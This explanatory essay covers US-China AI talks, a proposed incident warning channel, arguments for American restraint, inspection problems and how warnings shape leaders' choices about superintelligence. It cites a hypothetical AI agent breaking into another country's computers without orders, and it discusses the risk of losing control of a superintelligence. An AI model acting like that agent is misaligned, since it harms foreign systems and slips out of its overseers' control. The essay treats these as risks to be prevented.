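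On 10 November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said what he expected from the next meeting with China, due in Shenzhen during a summit on 18 and 19 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he wanted the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He also said that nobody should have illusions about their differences. At the same event, the Chinese ambassador, Xie Feng, said the case for peaceful coexistence had not changed and called for cooperation, according to 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026), a Chinese news report.

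The warning channel would be useful mainly for accidents. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country without being ordered to. Without a warning, the victim might mistake the break-in for an attack. But both governments would first have to make their companies report such incidents, and then agree on which were serious enough to pass on. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

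The talks show that the two governments can cooperate against a shared danger while they compete. The cooperation doesn't prove that neither government thinks everything is at stake, since Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 because the Cuban crisis had frightened them. But the talks have barely changed the contest. When Trump agreed to the channel in September, he also said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. McGuire thinks the relationship may not allow much more than these modest results.

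### Reassuring a rival

China can't learn from a warning channel what the United States would do if it won. Patell and Guest propose restraint to address this problem. A rival's greatest fear, which they call "trampling," is that the United States would use a decisive advantage to threaten the rival's survival. Under their strategy, the United States would decide not to trample its rivals even if it became able to do so easily, and would try to convince them of this in advance.

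One method is to attach a penalty to breaking the promise. A president could declare publicly that the United States will respect other countries' sovereignty, so that breaking his word would damage his reputation. Patell and Guest see two problems with such promises. A decisive advantage might be worth more than any reputation, so an aggressive government could make the promise, wait until it was strong enough, and then break it. American voters also might not punish a president for deceiving a foreign enemy, and the victims might no longer be able to punish him.

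The second problem is that intentions change. Chinese leaders might believe the current president but still worry about his successors, or suspect that having great power would change anyone. If each new president had a 90 percent chance of keeping the promise, the chance that five in a row would keep it would be only 59 percent.

Because of these problems, Patell and Guest also consider what they call foreclosure guarantees, which would make trampling difficult or impossible. Some of the mechanisms that might be most convincing depend on technology that doesn't exist yet. They admit that if a rival is certain that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and that it wants to use it, their proposed measures would probably not be enough.

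Real leaders are unlikely to be so certain. Suppose the Chinese leadership thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50 percent chance that the United States would then get it first, and a 40 percent chance that it would use it to destroy their state. Together these make a 6 percent chance of disaster. If an attack would remove this danger but carry a 5 percent risk of nuclear ruin, which they consider equally bad, they would attack. If American restraint lowered the 40 percent estimate to 20 percent, the danger would fall to 3 percent and they would wait, although they would still distrust the United States a good deal.

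A promise may also not need to last forever, since Chinese leaders who expect to catch up within ten years need to trust the United States only until then. Patell and Guest argue that restraint would also serve American interests, because even a war the United States won could do it terrible harm. They add that during the Cold War, American planners sometimes gave up some ability to win a nuclear war to make one less likely.

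Sharing safety research could help too. The United States told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised people from using nuclear weapons. Rendall and his co-authors suggest that it could likewise share methods of controlling AI, because no country gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence.

An agreement to stop racing would need inspections as well as goodwill, and experts disagree about whether inspectors could detect cheating. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to look different from ordinary commercial AI, which would make cheating easy to spot. In the RAND collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that military and civilian AI are often identical, so inspectors would have to see a country's economic and military secrets to tell them apart. If they are right, the inspections could give a suspicious government a reason to refuse the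 agreement.

### What happens when leaders are warned

People who warn leaders that superintelligence is dangerous may unintentionally encourage them to build it. In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, drafted mainly by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that extremely powerful new bombs might be possible and hinting that Germany was working on them. The letter helped start the American bomb programme. By the end of 1944, American investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, but the programme continued, and only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, is known to have left it on moral grounds.

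A warning can also encourage caution. In October 1983 Ronald Reagan watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, and wrote in his diary that it left him greatly depressed. Over the following months he spoke more about the common interest of the United States and the Soviet Union in avoiding war, and in 1987 he and Gorbachev agreed to abolish a class of missiles. The film was one of several influences on him, and he kept trying to build a defence against Soviet missiles.

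In his letter, Einstein warned about a weapon that an enemy might get first, whereas the film showed a disaster that would ruin both sides. Warnings about superintelligence usually contain both messages. Leaders who hear mainly that the winner will dominate the world have reason to race, while those who hear mainly that nobody may be able to control the machine have reason to seek an agreement, as they would if an asteroid were coming. Rendall and colleagues note that leaders who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction may underestimate the risk of losing control.

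Even the second message may not be enough if only one side hears it. Suppose a leader thinks that building superintelligence carries a 30 percent risk of losing control, and that a rival's success would be just as bad. He also thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the rival will go ahead if he holds back, so he builds. A warning that raises his estimate of the risk to 50 percent would not change his decision. But if the warning also reaches the rival and cuts its chance of going ahead to 20 percent, he is better off waiting, even if he still puts the risk of losing control at 30 percent.
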